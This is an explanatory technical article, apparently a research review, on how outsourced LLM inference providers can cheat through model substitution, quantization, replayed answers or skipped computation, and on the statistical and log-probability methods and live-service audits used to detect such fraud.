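# Detecting dishonest AI inference: model substitution, quantization fraud, distillation mimicry, cached answers and partial execution

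## How outsourced inference works and where a provider can cheat

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Most users of large language models send text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model on hardware it owns or rents and charges by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Some providers sell access to models whose weights (the numbers set during training) they keep secret. Others serve open-weight models, which anyone may download but few can afford to host. According to the deployment guide for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the smallest installation with 8-bit weights and a context of 128,000 tokens takes 16 data-centre GPUs (cited in *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

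The customer sees an answer and a model name, and the provider controls both. A provider that runs something cheaper than what it sold keeps the difference in cost. The verifier is whoever checks the provider's work, which may be the customer, an auditor acting for many customers, or another machine in a network of providers. The model name is only part of what the verifier has to check. Wu and colleagues write a provider's claim as a tuple (m, ν, q, φ, E), which stands for the model family, version, numerical precision, decoding and serving settings, and interface behaviour, such as the format of tool calls. The claimed model is the exact model, precision and settings that the provider says it runs.

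### From prompt to answer

The provider's software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, has 80 layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its own weights and also mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. The intermediate numbers the layers produce are called activations, or hidden states.

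After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so 0 means certainty and about −0.69 means a one-in-two chance.

The software then picks the next token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding, or temperature 0), or it can draw at random, with a higher temperature giving unlikely tokens a better chance. The randomness comes from a generator that yields the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current serving software draws with the Gumbel-max trick. The generator produces a noise value g for each token in the vocabulary, and the software selects the token with the largest ℓ + T·g, where ℓ is the logit and T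 the temperature. A fixed seed fixes the noise, so the choice depends only on the logits, and a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

### Why decode is slow and prefill is cheap

At every layer, attention uses a key and a value, each a list of numbers, for every earlier token. The server stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the cache's size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B at 16 bits, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a conversation of 128,000 tokens.

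Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the known tokens in one parallel pass and fills the cache. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. Both phases use the same arithmetic, but they differ in how much computation the GPU does with each weight it fetches from memory.

When decoding for a single user, a server must fetch all 140 GB of Llama-3-70B's weights to produce each token. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the server performs one operation per byte fetched. According to Singh's figures, an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. In prefill, the GPU applies each fetched weight to every token of the prompt,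 and a prompt of about 300 tokens is enough to keep those units busy. Engineers therefore call decode memory-bound and prefill compute-bound, as does *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Providers reduce the problem by batching, which means decoding for many users together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Each user's KV cache still needs its own fetch. In practice, Karvonen and colleagues write, prefill often reaches three to five times the throughput of decode. A verifier with a copy of the model can therefore run a finished answer through it in a single prefill, using a fraction of the GPU time it took to generate the answer. A cheating provider can also exploit this difference in speed.

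### Where the savings are

A provider's first chance to cheat comes before any model runs. In a replay, the provider returns a stored answer, or stored evidence of a computation, instead of running the model, and saves nearly the whole cost of the request. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a provider that sends cached or templated responses to repeated or similar queries. Replay differs from prefix caching, an ordinary optimisation in which the server keeps the keys and values of a shared opening, such as a long system prompt, and reuses them across requests. Prefix caching is lossless, and the model still computes the answer.

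Next the server sends the request to a model. In model substitution, the provider answers with a different model from the one it claims to use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B in place of Llama-3.1-405B. At 16 bits the larger model's weights take 810 GB and the smaller one's 140 GB, so the server stores less than a fifth as much weight data and reads less than a fifth as much at each decoding step. Distillation mimicry is a form of substitution that uses a cheaper model trained to imitate the claimed one. The provider pays for the training once and saves about as much on each request as it would with any other model of the same size, but the answers resemble the claimed model's much more closely.

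In quantization fraud, the provider runs the claimed model but stores its weights, and sometimes its KV cache, at lower precision than it promised. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

| Precision of the weights | Size of the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed | Room left for the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 20 GB, about 61,000 tokens |
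| 8 bits | 70 GB | 1 | 10 GB, about 30,000 tokens |
| 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 | 45 GB, about 137,000 tokens |

These figures assume Llama-3-70B's 16-bit cache and ignore other working memory. With 8-bit weights, the provider needs one GPU instead of two. With 4-bit weights, it still needs only one and has more than twice the original memory for users' conversations, so it can batch more of them. Decoding is also faster, because its speed depends mostly on how many bytes the GPU fetches.

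Partial execution means running the claimed model but skipping layers, experts, context or generation steps. Leaving out 8 of 80 layers saves about a tenth of the work. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router activates a few parallel sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and a provider can activate fewer than the design calls for. It can also drop the early part of a long conversation, which saves prefill work and cache memory, or cut short the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists all of these as money-saving cheats and adds unverified speculative decoding. In honest speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them in one parallel pass, and the server keeps only those that pass, but a cheating provider skips the check.

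A provider that expects an inspection can also use cheap generation with later prefill. It writes the answer with a small model, then passes the finished text once through the claimed model to produce genuine activations and log-probabilities for a verifier. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run and prefill has three to five times the throughput of decode, the whole operation costs roughly 30 to 43 percent as much as honest generation. Song calls this practice laundering, but notes that it becomes legitimate speculative decoding if every token in the final answer also satisfies the claimed model's sampling rule. The activations are genuine in either case, so whether the provider has cheated depends on the tokens.

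A provider can also inflate the bill by reporting more tokens than it used, without changing the computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a temptation for providers, especially where the customer pays for reasoning that the provider hides.

### Why two honest runs can differ

The obvious check would be to run the claimed model on the same prompt with the same seed and see whether the answers match. It fails because computers round. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that Horace He of that AI company published in September 2025, gives a sum that any laptop can reproduce:

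(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of significant digits. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes none of the digits the format can keep, so the 0.1 disappears. A language model adds up thousands of products for every activation, and because of this rounding, adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total.

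The order changes mostly because of batching. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, divide up a sum according to the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a customer can neither see nor control. Even if each kernel gives the same result every time for the same batch, He writes, the service will still look random from outside. *LLM-42* (2026) traces how the rounding differences spread from kernel to kernel and layer to layer until they reach the tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not help because a seed controls the random draw and does not affect rounding.

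Batch size is only one source of this nondeterminism, meaning small numerical differences between honest runs of the same model on the same input. Serving software may also split a long prompt into chunks, score several drafted tokens at once, or evict part of the KV cache and recompute it later. *Vosti* (2026) lists these among the ways one request can take many paths through a server. Other sources, according to Karvonen and colleagues, are the GPU type, the Nvidia software version and, in mixture-of-experts models, competition for experts between different users' tokens.

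A difference in the last digit usually changes nothing, but occasionally two candidate tokens are almost tied and it changes which one is chosen. Everything after that token can then differ. In He's essay, 1,000 greedy runs of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, produced 80 different answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

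Engineers can remove much of this variation. With kernels that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 runs gave identical output, though in a separate speed test the improved deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. By 2026 the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang both had a deterministic mode, according to *CoRun* (2026). But two implementations that are each deterministic can still disagree with each other, a problem that *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses. A verifier can insist on exact equality only if it matches the provider's hardware and software down to the kernels, which is rarely possible with a commercial service.

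The usual solution is to feed the provider's tokens through a reference copy of the model by prefill, compare position by position, and allow for some disagreement. Because the verifier does not generate its own answer, one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. In the scheme of Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier computes a score S for how far a batch of outputs departs from the reference and flags the provider if S exceeds a threshold τ. It sets τ beforehand from calibration runs on trusted hardware, pooled over every configuration it regards as acceptable.

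Any threshold allows false positives, where an honest provider is flagged as cheating, and false negatives, where a cheating provider passes as honest. Raising τ reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Even if a test wrongly flags only one honest batch in a hundred, running it daily will flag an honest provider three or four times a year. Accepting more kinds of hardware widens the range of honest scores, which makes small deviations harder to detect. This is a particular problem for detecting quantization fraud, because lower precision is itself a form of rounding.

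### What a verifier may have

A verifier who sees only the text of a provider's answers can still test the service by comparing it with a trusted one. The verifier in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sends ordinary chat requests, is limited to a few hundred output tokens per audit, and compares the replies with those of a deployment it trusts, such as the model developer's own service. This can show that the two services behave differently, but Wu and colleagues stress that it cannot show which part of the provider's claim is false or whether anyone intended to deceive.

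Log-probabilities carry much more information per token than text does, but access to them depends on the provider. When Cai and colleagues surveyed commercial interfaces in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned values for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Providers can also restrict access later, as several large ones did with a feature for adjusting logits after researchers used it to reconstruct the full distribution. Even when a provider returns log-probabilities, it could have generated the text with another model and then obtained the values from the claimed one.

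A cooperating provider can send extracts of the model's activations, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token. A verifier that has the claimed model's weights can recompute them from the same text and compare. A match shows that the claimed model could have processed the text but not that it wrote it, so Karvonen and colleagues call such evidence a proof of "reconstructability".

A verifier can hold its own copy of an open-weight model's weights and, given the full prompt and the sampling seed, check every token. But Song notes that customers of a closed model have neither the weights nor the seed, and often lack the full prompt because providers insert hidden instructions.

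A closed provider can instead publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. In the simplest construction, which Guo and colleagues describe, the provider cryptographically hashes the weights together with a random number and publishes the result. It cannot later find other weights that match the published value. The auditor in *NanoZK* (2026) has only such a value to identify the weights. A commitment alone does not show that the provider used the committed weights for a given answer, so the provider must also prove that link. It also does not show that the weights belong to the advertised model, because a provider could commit to a cheaper one from the start.

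### How far the provider will go

How strong a check must be depends on what the provider wants. Guo and colleagues assume a rational provider that cheats only to cut its costs or charge customers more. They exclude attacks that make serving more expensive, and assume that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests, since cheating less often would hardly be worthwhile. A check is strong enough against such a provider if it makes cheating cost more than it saves, even if cheating remains possible.

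A provider can afford some evasion within that budget. It can answer a share p of requests with the claimed model and the rest with a substitute. As p rises, the mixture becomes harder to distinguish from the claimed model, but the savings fall in proportion, so a provider that substitutes on one request in ten saves only a tenth as much as one that always substitutes. A provider can also classify each request, as Wu and colleagues describe, and send likely audits to the claimed model and everything else to a cheaper one. If the test questions are public and finite in number, a lookup table is enough. Secret questions remain useful for longer, but they can leak or become recognisable through repeated use. *One Token Is Enough* grades providers by how they evade detection, from an oblivious provider that substitutes without looking at the traffic, through one that filters out known audit prompts,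 to one that tries to reproduce the claimed model's answer distributions on arbitrary short-answer prompts.

Other providers will spend more than they save on any single request, perhaps to win a contract or protect their reputation. Some may also care about the content of the answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* considers a malicious provider who alters responses to steer a client's decisions or spread misinformation. Such a provider could run the claimed model in full, collect all the evidence, and return something else. Arguments based on the cost of cheating do not apply to it, so a verifier worried about such a provider needs evidence that ties the returned tokens to the computation.

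### Disclosed changes and honest faults

A provider that openly announces a change of model does not commit fraud by making it, because the announcement changes what the provider claims to run. The clearest examples from 2026 are safety measures. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated classifiers examine every request to its Claude Fable models. Flagged requests in offensive cybersecurity, biology and a narrow part of AI development may go to a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, the response includes the name of the model that answered, and Anthropic charges Opus rates for Opus responses. App users can turn switching off. Developers using the API must turn it on themselves and, according to Anthropic's June 2026 developer guide, name the fallback model in the request.

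OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, whose high-risk traffic goes to the less capable GPT-5.2. The request logs show which model answered. OpenAI added an on-screen notice first to a test version of the command-line program, with other clients to follow, so for a time some users could learn of the switch only from the logs or the documentation. GPT-5.6 has a different procedure, in which users see a message that their request needs extra safety checks, with an option to retry on a faster model that may be less capable.

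A case from June 2026 is borderline. Anthropic had stated in the system card of Claude Fable 5, the technical document released with the model, that it would make the model less effective on requests aimed at frontier AI development. It did not tell users when this happened to them. After protests, the company made the measure visible and apologised (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them. The company had disclosed the policy and had no evident savings to gain, but customers could not tell when an answer had been weakened. A verifier can set the affected answers aside only if the provider discloses the measure on each affected request, as well as in a general document such as the system card.

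OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how its marketplace, which passes requests on to many competing providers, labels the precision of open-weight models. The labels range from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, and customers can filter by them. Customers who set no filter may get any level, and the document warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. A provider serving a 4-bit model commits quantization fraud if it sells the model as 16-bit, but not if it sells it as 4-bit. Precision can also be labelled "unknown", in which case the provider has made no claim about it for a verifier to test.

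## Detecting model substitution from text alone

A customer who suspects model substitution can send the same prompts to the suspect endpoint (the web address where a provider serves a given model) and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, called the reference. The reference may be open weights running on the customer's own hardware or the developer's official service. Because a model's answers to the same prompt usually differ, the customer collects many answers from each source and tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample problem.

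Such a test assumes that the two distributions are equal and rejects that assumption only if the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The verifier chooses the significance level, the false positive rate it will tolerate, which is often 5 percent. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, so 80 percent power means a 20 percent false negative rate.

### Comparing whole answers

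*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) puts the problem in this form for language models. The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256²⁵⁰ possible answers of 250 tokens. A few hundred samples may not contain an exact repeat, in which case counting identical answers is useless.

Gao and colleagues measure partial overlap instead. Their string kernel k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. From it they compute a maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

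MMD = (average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average k between one of each)

Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, two endpoint answers at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 11. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the MMD would be close to zero. To see how large the MMD can get by chance, the verifier can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new sets, recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. At a 5 percent significance level, it rejects the hypothesis that both sides ran the same model if the original MMD is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled values.

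The researchers ran simulations with five open models from Mistral and Meta, using 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet and collecting ten 50-token answers to each. With those 250 answers, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized copies and copies whose text carried a hidden watermark. They then compared 13 models, using characters instead of tokens because commercial endpoints often return only text. The test had 100 percent power for every swap except within the Llama family, where its power was 75 percent for Llama-3.1 8B against Llama-3.1 70B. This exception covers one of the likeliest frauds, since a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute for a provider that wants to save money.

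### Ranking one answer among many

The MMD test needs several answers from the endpoint to each prompt, and a provider can easily notice repeated requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, moved the repetition to the verifier's own machine. Their test has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a prompt to the endpoint once and draws 100 answers to it from its own copy of the model.
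2. It scores all 101 answers with the reference model. At each position it ranks the whole vocabulary by the reference's probabilities and notes the rank of the token that appears in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.
3. It computes r, the fraction of reference answers that score below the endpoint's answer, and breaks ties at random.
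4. It does the same for 100 prompts and checks whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Another model will tend to use tokens that rank too low or too high, so its values of r bunch together. The verifier measures the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which sorts the n values and adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced points:

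ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and capped answers at 30 tokens. They let the provider substitute on a fraction of requests and averaged the rank test's power over all fractions from 0 to 1. Against 4-bit copies of three small open models, average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test with the same number of endpoint calls. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test's average power was 0.05, no better than the false positive rate. Complete replacement by a different model was easier to detect, and the rank test detected it better than MMD did across the pairs of models they tried. The method works only for models whose weights the verifier can run.

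### Asking for a random number

A verifier can estimate a model's whole answer distribution from a modest sample if the question has a one-word answer, because the probability is concentrated on a few strings instead of being spread over the enormous number of possible long answers. *One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. Asked 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

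The full set of questions covers ten tasks, such as naming a random letter, colour, animal or city, or flipping a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 question types. Tomáš Bruckner, the author, asked 165 models on the OpenRouter marketplace each type of question at temperature 1, 30 times for most models and 15 times for expensive ones, with a few more runs at temperature 0. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44. He compares two models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, averaged over the question types. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

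To measure error rates, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves. The median distance was 0.140 between halves from the same model and 0.463 between halves from different models. A verifier accepts an endpoint's claim if the distance between the endpoint's answers and the reference is below a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

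| Question types used | Queries at 15 per type | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These rates are good enough to screen endpoints but not to accuse a provider of cheating. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints cheated, an auditor who checked all 1,000 with the full set at this threshold would catch about 46 cheaters and also flag about 69 honest endpoints. The split-half design makes the method look more accurate than it is, because both halves come from the same mix of servers. When the reference came from a different provider, the probability that an honest endpoint scored closer to it than an impostor did fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The method does not cover models that always reason before they answer, because hidden reasoning changes the distribution of the final word.

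Ventor-QTest, from Wu and colleagues, also uses one-token answers but takes the reference distribution directly from the log-probabilities of a trusted service. The prompts describe virtual draws, fair or weighted, among a few digits. The verifier asks the reference once for each of 12 prompts and the endpoint 50 times, a total of 600 one-token calls to the endpoint. It counts how often each digit comes back and puts rare or malformed answers into a category called "other". Then it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the endpoint's distribution Q from the reference distribution P:

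D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y))

An endpoint that splits 70 to 30 between two digits where the reference splits evenly has a divergence of 0.08. Small samples produce a positive divergence even when the distributions are equal, so Wu and colleagues simulate an honest endpoint 20,000 times and subtract the average divergence. They call the mean over the 12 prompts the average fidelity loss. By their calculation, 600 calls give 90 percent power to detect a divergence of about 0.03, with a 5 percent chance of any false positive in the whole audit. At list prices, auditing one provider costs a third of a cent.

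Another component of Ventor-QTest looks for services that are usually faithful but sometimes go badly wrong, which averages can miss. The endpoint writes a sequence, and the reference then gives its token probabilities at each of 500 positions. At each position, the verifier takes the surprise of the endpoint's token, −ln p, and subtracts the average surprise expected under the reference distribution. For a faithful endpoint, these differences average about zero. The verifier repeats the procedure 20 times and examines the runs with the largest deviations, which Wu and colleagues call extreme fidelity loss.

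They applied both components to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, on DeepSeek's official service and six others. They also ran Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in which a model works at a computer's command line.

| Service | Average fidelity loss | Largest deviation in 20 runs | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.0007 | 0.035 | 48 |
| DeepInfra (declared 8-bit) | 0.119 | 0.035 | 46 |
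| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.060 | 33 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.029 | 53 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.020 | 38 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.050 | 52 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.029 | 45 |

All six outside services failed the test of averages, and the official one passed. But the size of the loss was almost unrelated to how well the model worked. Aliyun had by far the largest loss but passed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek itself. DigitalOcean did worst on the tasks and had the largest deviation in the long runs, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow server could explain without any change of model. The experiment also included no outside service known to be honest, so it cannot show how often the test would flag a provider that runs the right weights on different software.

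### What audits of live services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest and flagged 11 endpoints. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon on three, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed on every model tested. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together, as the paper discloses. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

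Later audits found differences at a similar or higher rate. *One Token Is Enough* compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model, and ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5 percent of pairs of different models. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, introduced IRIS, a test that prompts a model for short random strings of digits or coin flips and feeds the replies to a trained classifier. They compared one open-weight model across OpenRouter's providers and could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and kernels. If nearly every pair of providers can be told apart this way, a detected difference is weak evidence of fraud.

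Some differences in output come from text processing rather than the model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's inference service, the MMD test rejected it every time, while the rank test rejected it in only 19 percent of trials. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the MMD test's rejection rate to 21 percent. For a small Llama model at two providers, Nebius and Novita, both tests rejected it in at least 94 percent of trials.

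Bruckner's survey also found a suspicious match between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as between two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent.

The evidence of outright substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited eight models on each of three services using LLMmap, an older tool that sends a few specially designed questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a library of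 known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised.

To test the tools, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three serving a substitute model. LLMmap flagged honest endpoints in 3 percent of trials and missed substitutes in 5 percent. The MMD test flagged honest endpoints in 4.7 percent and missed substitutes in 18.7 percent. The researchers attributed these misses to substitutes whose output closely resembles the claimed model's.

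Some of the 11 mismatches look like fraud. At one service, GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and at two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its version without reasoning. Others make little sense as a way to save money. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5. Two services' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet came within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest, which a model that small could hardly do. LLMmap can identify only models in its library, so these endpoints may have run something else, or sent hard questions to a stronger model. The 11 mismatches are good evidence that something was wrong with these services, but weaker evidence of which models they ran.

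An endpoint can also match the genuine model's fingerprint and still perform much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent on Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning cut short. More expensive endpoints were no more accurate, relative to the official service, than cheap ones.

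Some developers now check other companies' deployments of their models. Moonshot AI began testing providers of its Kimi K2 model in 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, its Kimi Vendor Verifier makes about 4,000 calls to each service. It compares the results with Moonshot's own on tool calls, image input, long reasoning and programming tasks. This directly measures whether customers get a working model, and it can catch a faulty tool-call format that a test on random digits would miss. It is less suited to catching a substitute that performs well on the suite's tasks.

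### Substituting on only some requests

A short calculation shows how much harder partial substitution is to detect. Let P be the distribution of the claimed model's answers, R that of the substitute and q the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. The customer then receives answers from the mixture

Q = (1 − q)P + qR

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference in their probabilities. For the mixture it is

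½ Σ |(1 − q)P(y) + qR(y) − P(y)| = q × ½ Σ |R(y) − P(y)|

So substitution on a tenth of requests leaves a tenth of the distance. The number of samples the verifier needs grows faster than that. Suppose it gives every answer a score and averages the scores of n answers. Full substitution would shift the average by Δ, and partial substitution shifts it by qΔ. The random error of the average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one score. For the shift to exceed the random error by a factor c, the verifier needs

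n ≥ c²σ² / (q²Δ²)

For a one-sided test with 5 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, c is about 2.5. Because n grows as 1/q², a test that needs 250 answers to detect full substitution needs about 25,000 at q = 10 percent. An MMD test also needs 100 times as many answers. The MMD is a squared distance, so at q = 10 percent it falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and its random error is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

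Zhang, Zhang and Qin identify an exception. Suppose the substitute gives, with probability t, answers that the claimed model almost never gives. The verifier can then wait for one such tell-tale answer. The probability of seeing none in n requests is (1 − qt)ⁿ, so to keep false negatives below a rate δ it needs only

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (qt)

With q = 10 percent, t = 50 percent and δ = 5 percent, that is 60 requests. But the claimed model must give such answers less than once in about 1,200 requests, or the false positive rate over 60 requests could exceed 5 percent. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of reference answers.

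In a diagnostic test on 17 commercial models, IRIS came close to this more favourable rule. It needed about 16 requests to separate honest service from 20 percent substitution, 32 for 10 percent and 64 for 5 percent. The version intended for real audits controls false positives more cautiously, and the number of requests it needs grows in proportion to 1/q². With 80 requests, it detected 30 percent substitution with an average power of 85 percent and a false positive rate of 1.7 percent. Those figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of claimed model and substitute. The other 54 were excluded because the models were too similar, and many were close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models.

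Differences between honest services limit detection more than the cost of larger samples does. A hundred of Wu and colleagues' 600-call audits would cost about 33 cents at list prices. In Bruckner's data, the same model at two providers was typically 0.227 apart, against 0.140 for two samples from a single deployment, so changing provider alone adds roughly 0.09. Substituting on a tenth of requests adds at most about 0.05 to the true divergence, even if the substitute never gives an answer that the claimed model would give. A larger sample measures the total more precisely but cannot separate the two causes. To separate them, the verifier needs a reference running on nearly the same hardware and software as the provider.

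### Recognising the audit

Sixty thousand requests for a random digit would also be conspicuous. If the provider recognises the audit and answers it with the claimed model, q is 0 in the auditor's sample however large it is for customers, and no sample size will reveal the substitution.

Some tests are easier for a provider to recognize than others. Gao and colleagues send each prompt about ten times with the same fixed instruction, and Ventor-QTest sends each of its 12 prompts 50 times. Even ordinary serving software can reveal this repetition through prefix caching. In Bruckner's survey, 13.4 percent of requests hit the cache. He proposes that auditors reword and translate the questions again for each audit so that a provider cannot keep a list of them. He has not yet tested whether the answer distributions stay the same after rewording.

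Rewording also leaves the length of the answers unchanged. A provider could run the claimed model whenever the customer limits the answer to a few tokens. Those requests cost little to serve honestly, since decoding is the expensive phase. This would defeat every test that relies on one-word answers, even if the provider didn't understand what the questions were for.

Zhu and colleagues' rank test goes furthest towards hiding the audit. It sends each prompt only once and uses real users' prompts from WildChat. That dataset is public, however, so a provider could still recognise the prompts with a lookup table. A customer can avoid this by testing with its own past requests, sent from its usual account. If the audit requests follow the same distribution as the rest of the customer's traffic, the provider cannot lower q for the audit without also lowering it for the customer's other requests.

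A provider can still choose which prompts to send to a substitute model. Zhu and colleagues allow q to depend on the prompt, and they point out that a provider who knew the method could keep the claimed model for prompts likely to produce unusual ranks. They have not tested the rank test against such a provider. It would run the cheaper model on prompts that both models answer alike and the claimed model on the rest, so its savings would depend on the share of prompts answered alike. It could increase that share by training the substitute to imitate the claimed model's answers.

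## Checks on log-probabilities

A substitute may give the same answers as the claimed model but assign different probabilities to the words it does not choose. Log-probabilities show how likely each candidate token was, not just which one was drawn. Suppose the claimed model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and a cheaper copy gives it 0.52. By the sample-size rule for a shift in an average, a verifier who sees only answers needs about 3,900 of them to detect the difference. A verifier who also sees log-probabilities needs only one answer, because the log-probability of "yes" is −0.693 for the claimed model and −0.654 for the copy.

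That gap of 0.039 is far larger than some differences between honest runs. In the forum post *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user reports that two programs running the same model on the same type of GPU gave log-probabilities 0.001 to 0.002 apart. An interface that returns the 20 most likely tokens also gives the verifier 20 log-probabilities at every position, mostly for tokens other than the one in the text.

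### How LOGIC works

Inference.net runs a network in which anyone with a suitable GPU, from a laptop's to a data centre's, can serve models for payment. Amar Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, describes the company's method for checking these providers:

1. At each position, the provider records the k most likely tokens and their log-probabilities, and returns them with the answer. The software rounds the values to the nearest 0.001 and compresses them. With k = 20, they take up 25 to 31 bytes per token.
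2. The verifier picks S positions at random from the decode phase, ten by default. It gives its own copy of the model the prompt and the answer up to each position, and computes the k most likely next tokens.
3. It keeps the tokens that appear in both lists. If the lists share m tokens, it records their overlap as m/(2k − m), the Jaccard similarity. Two lists of ten with eight tokens in common have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67.
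4. It pools the provider's log-probabilities for the shared tokens from all positions into one set and its own into another, and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
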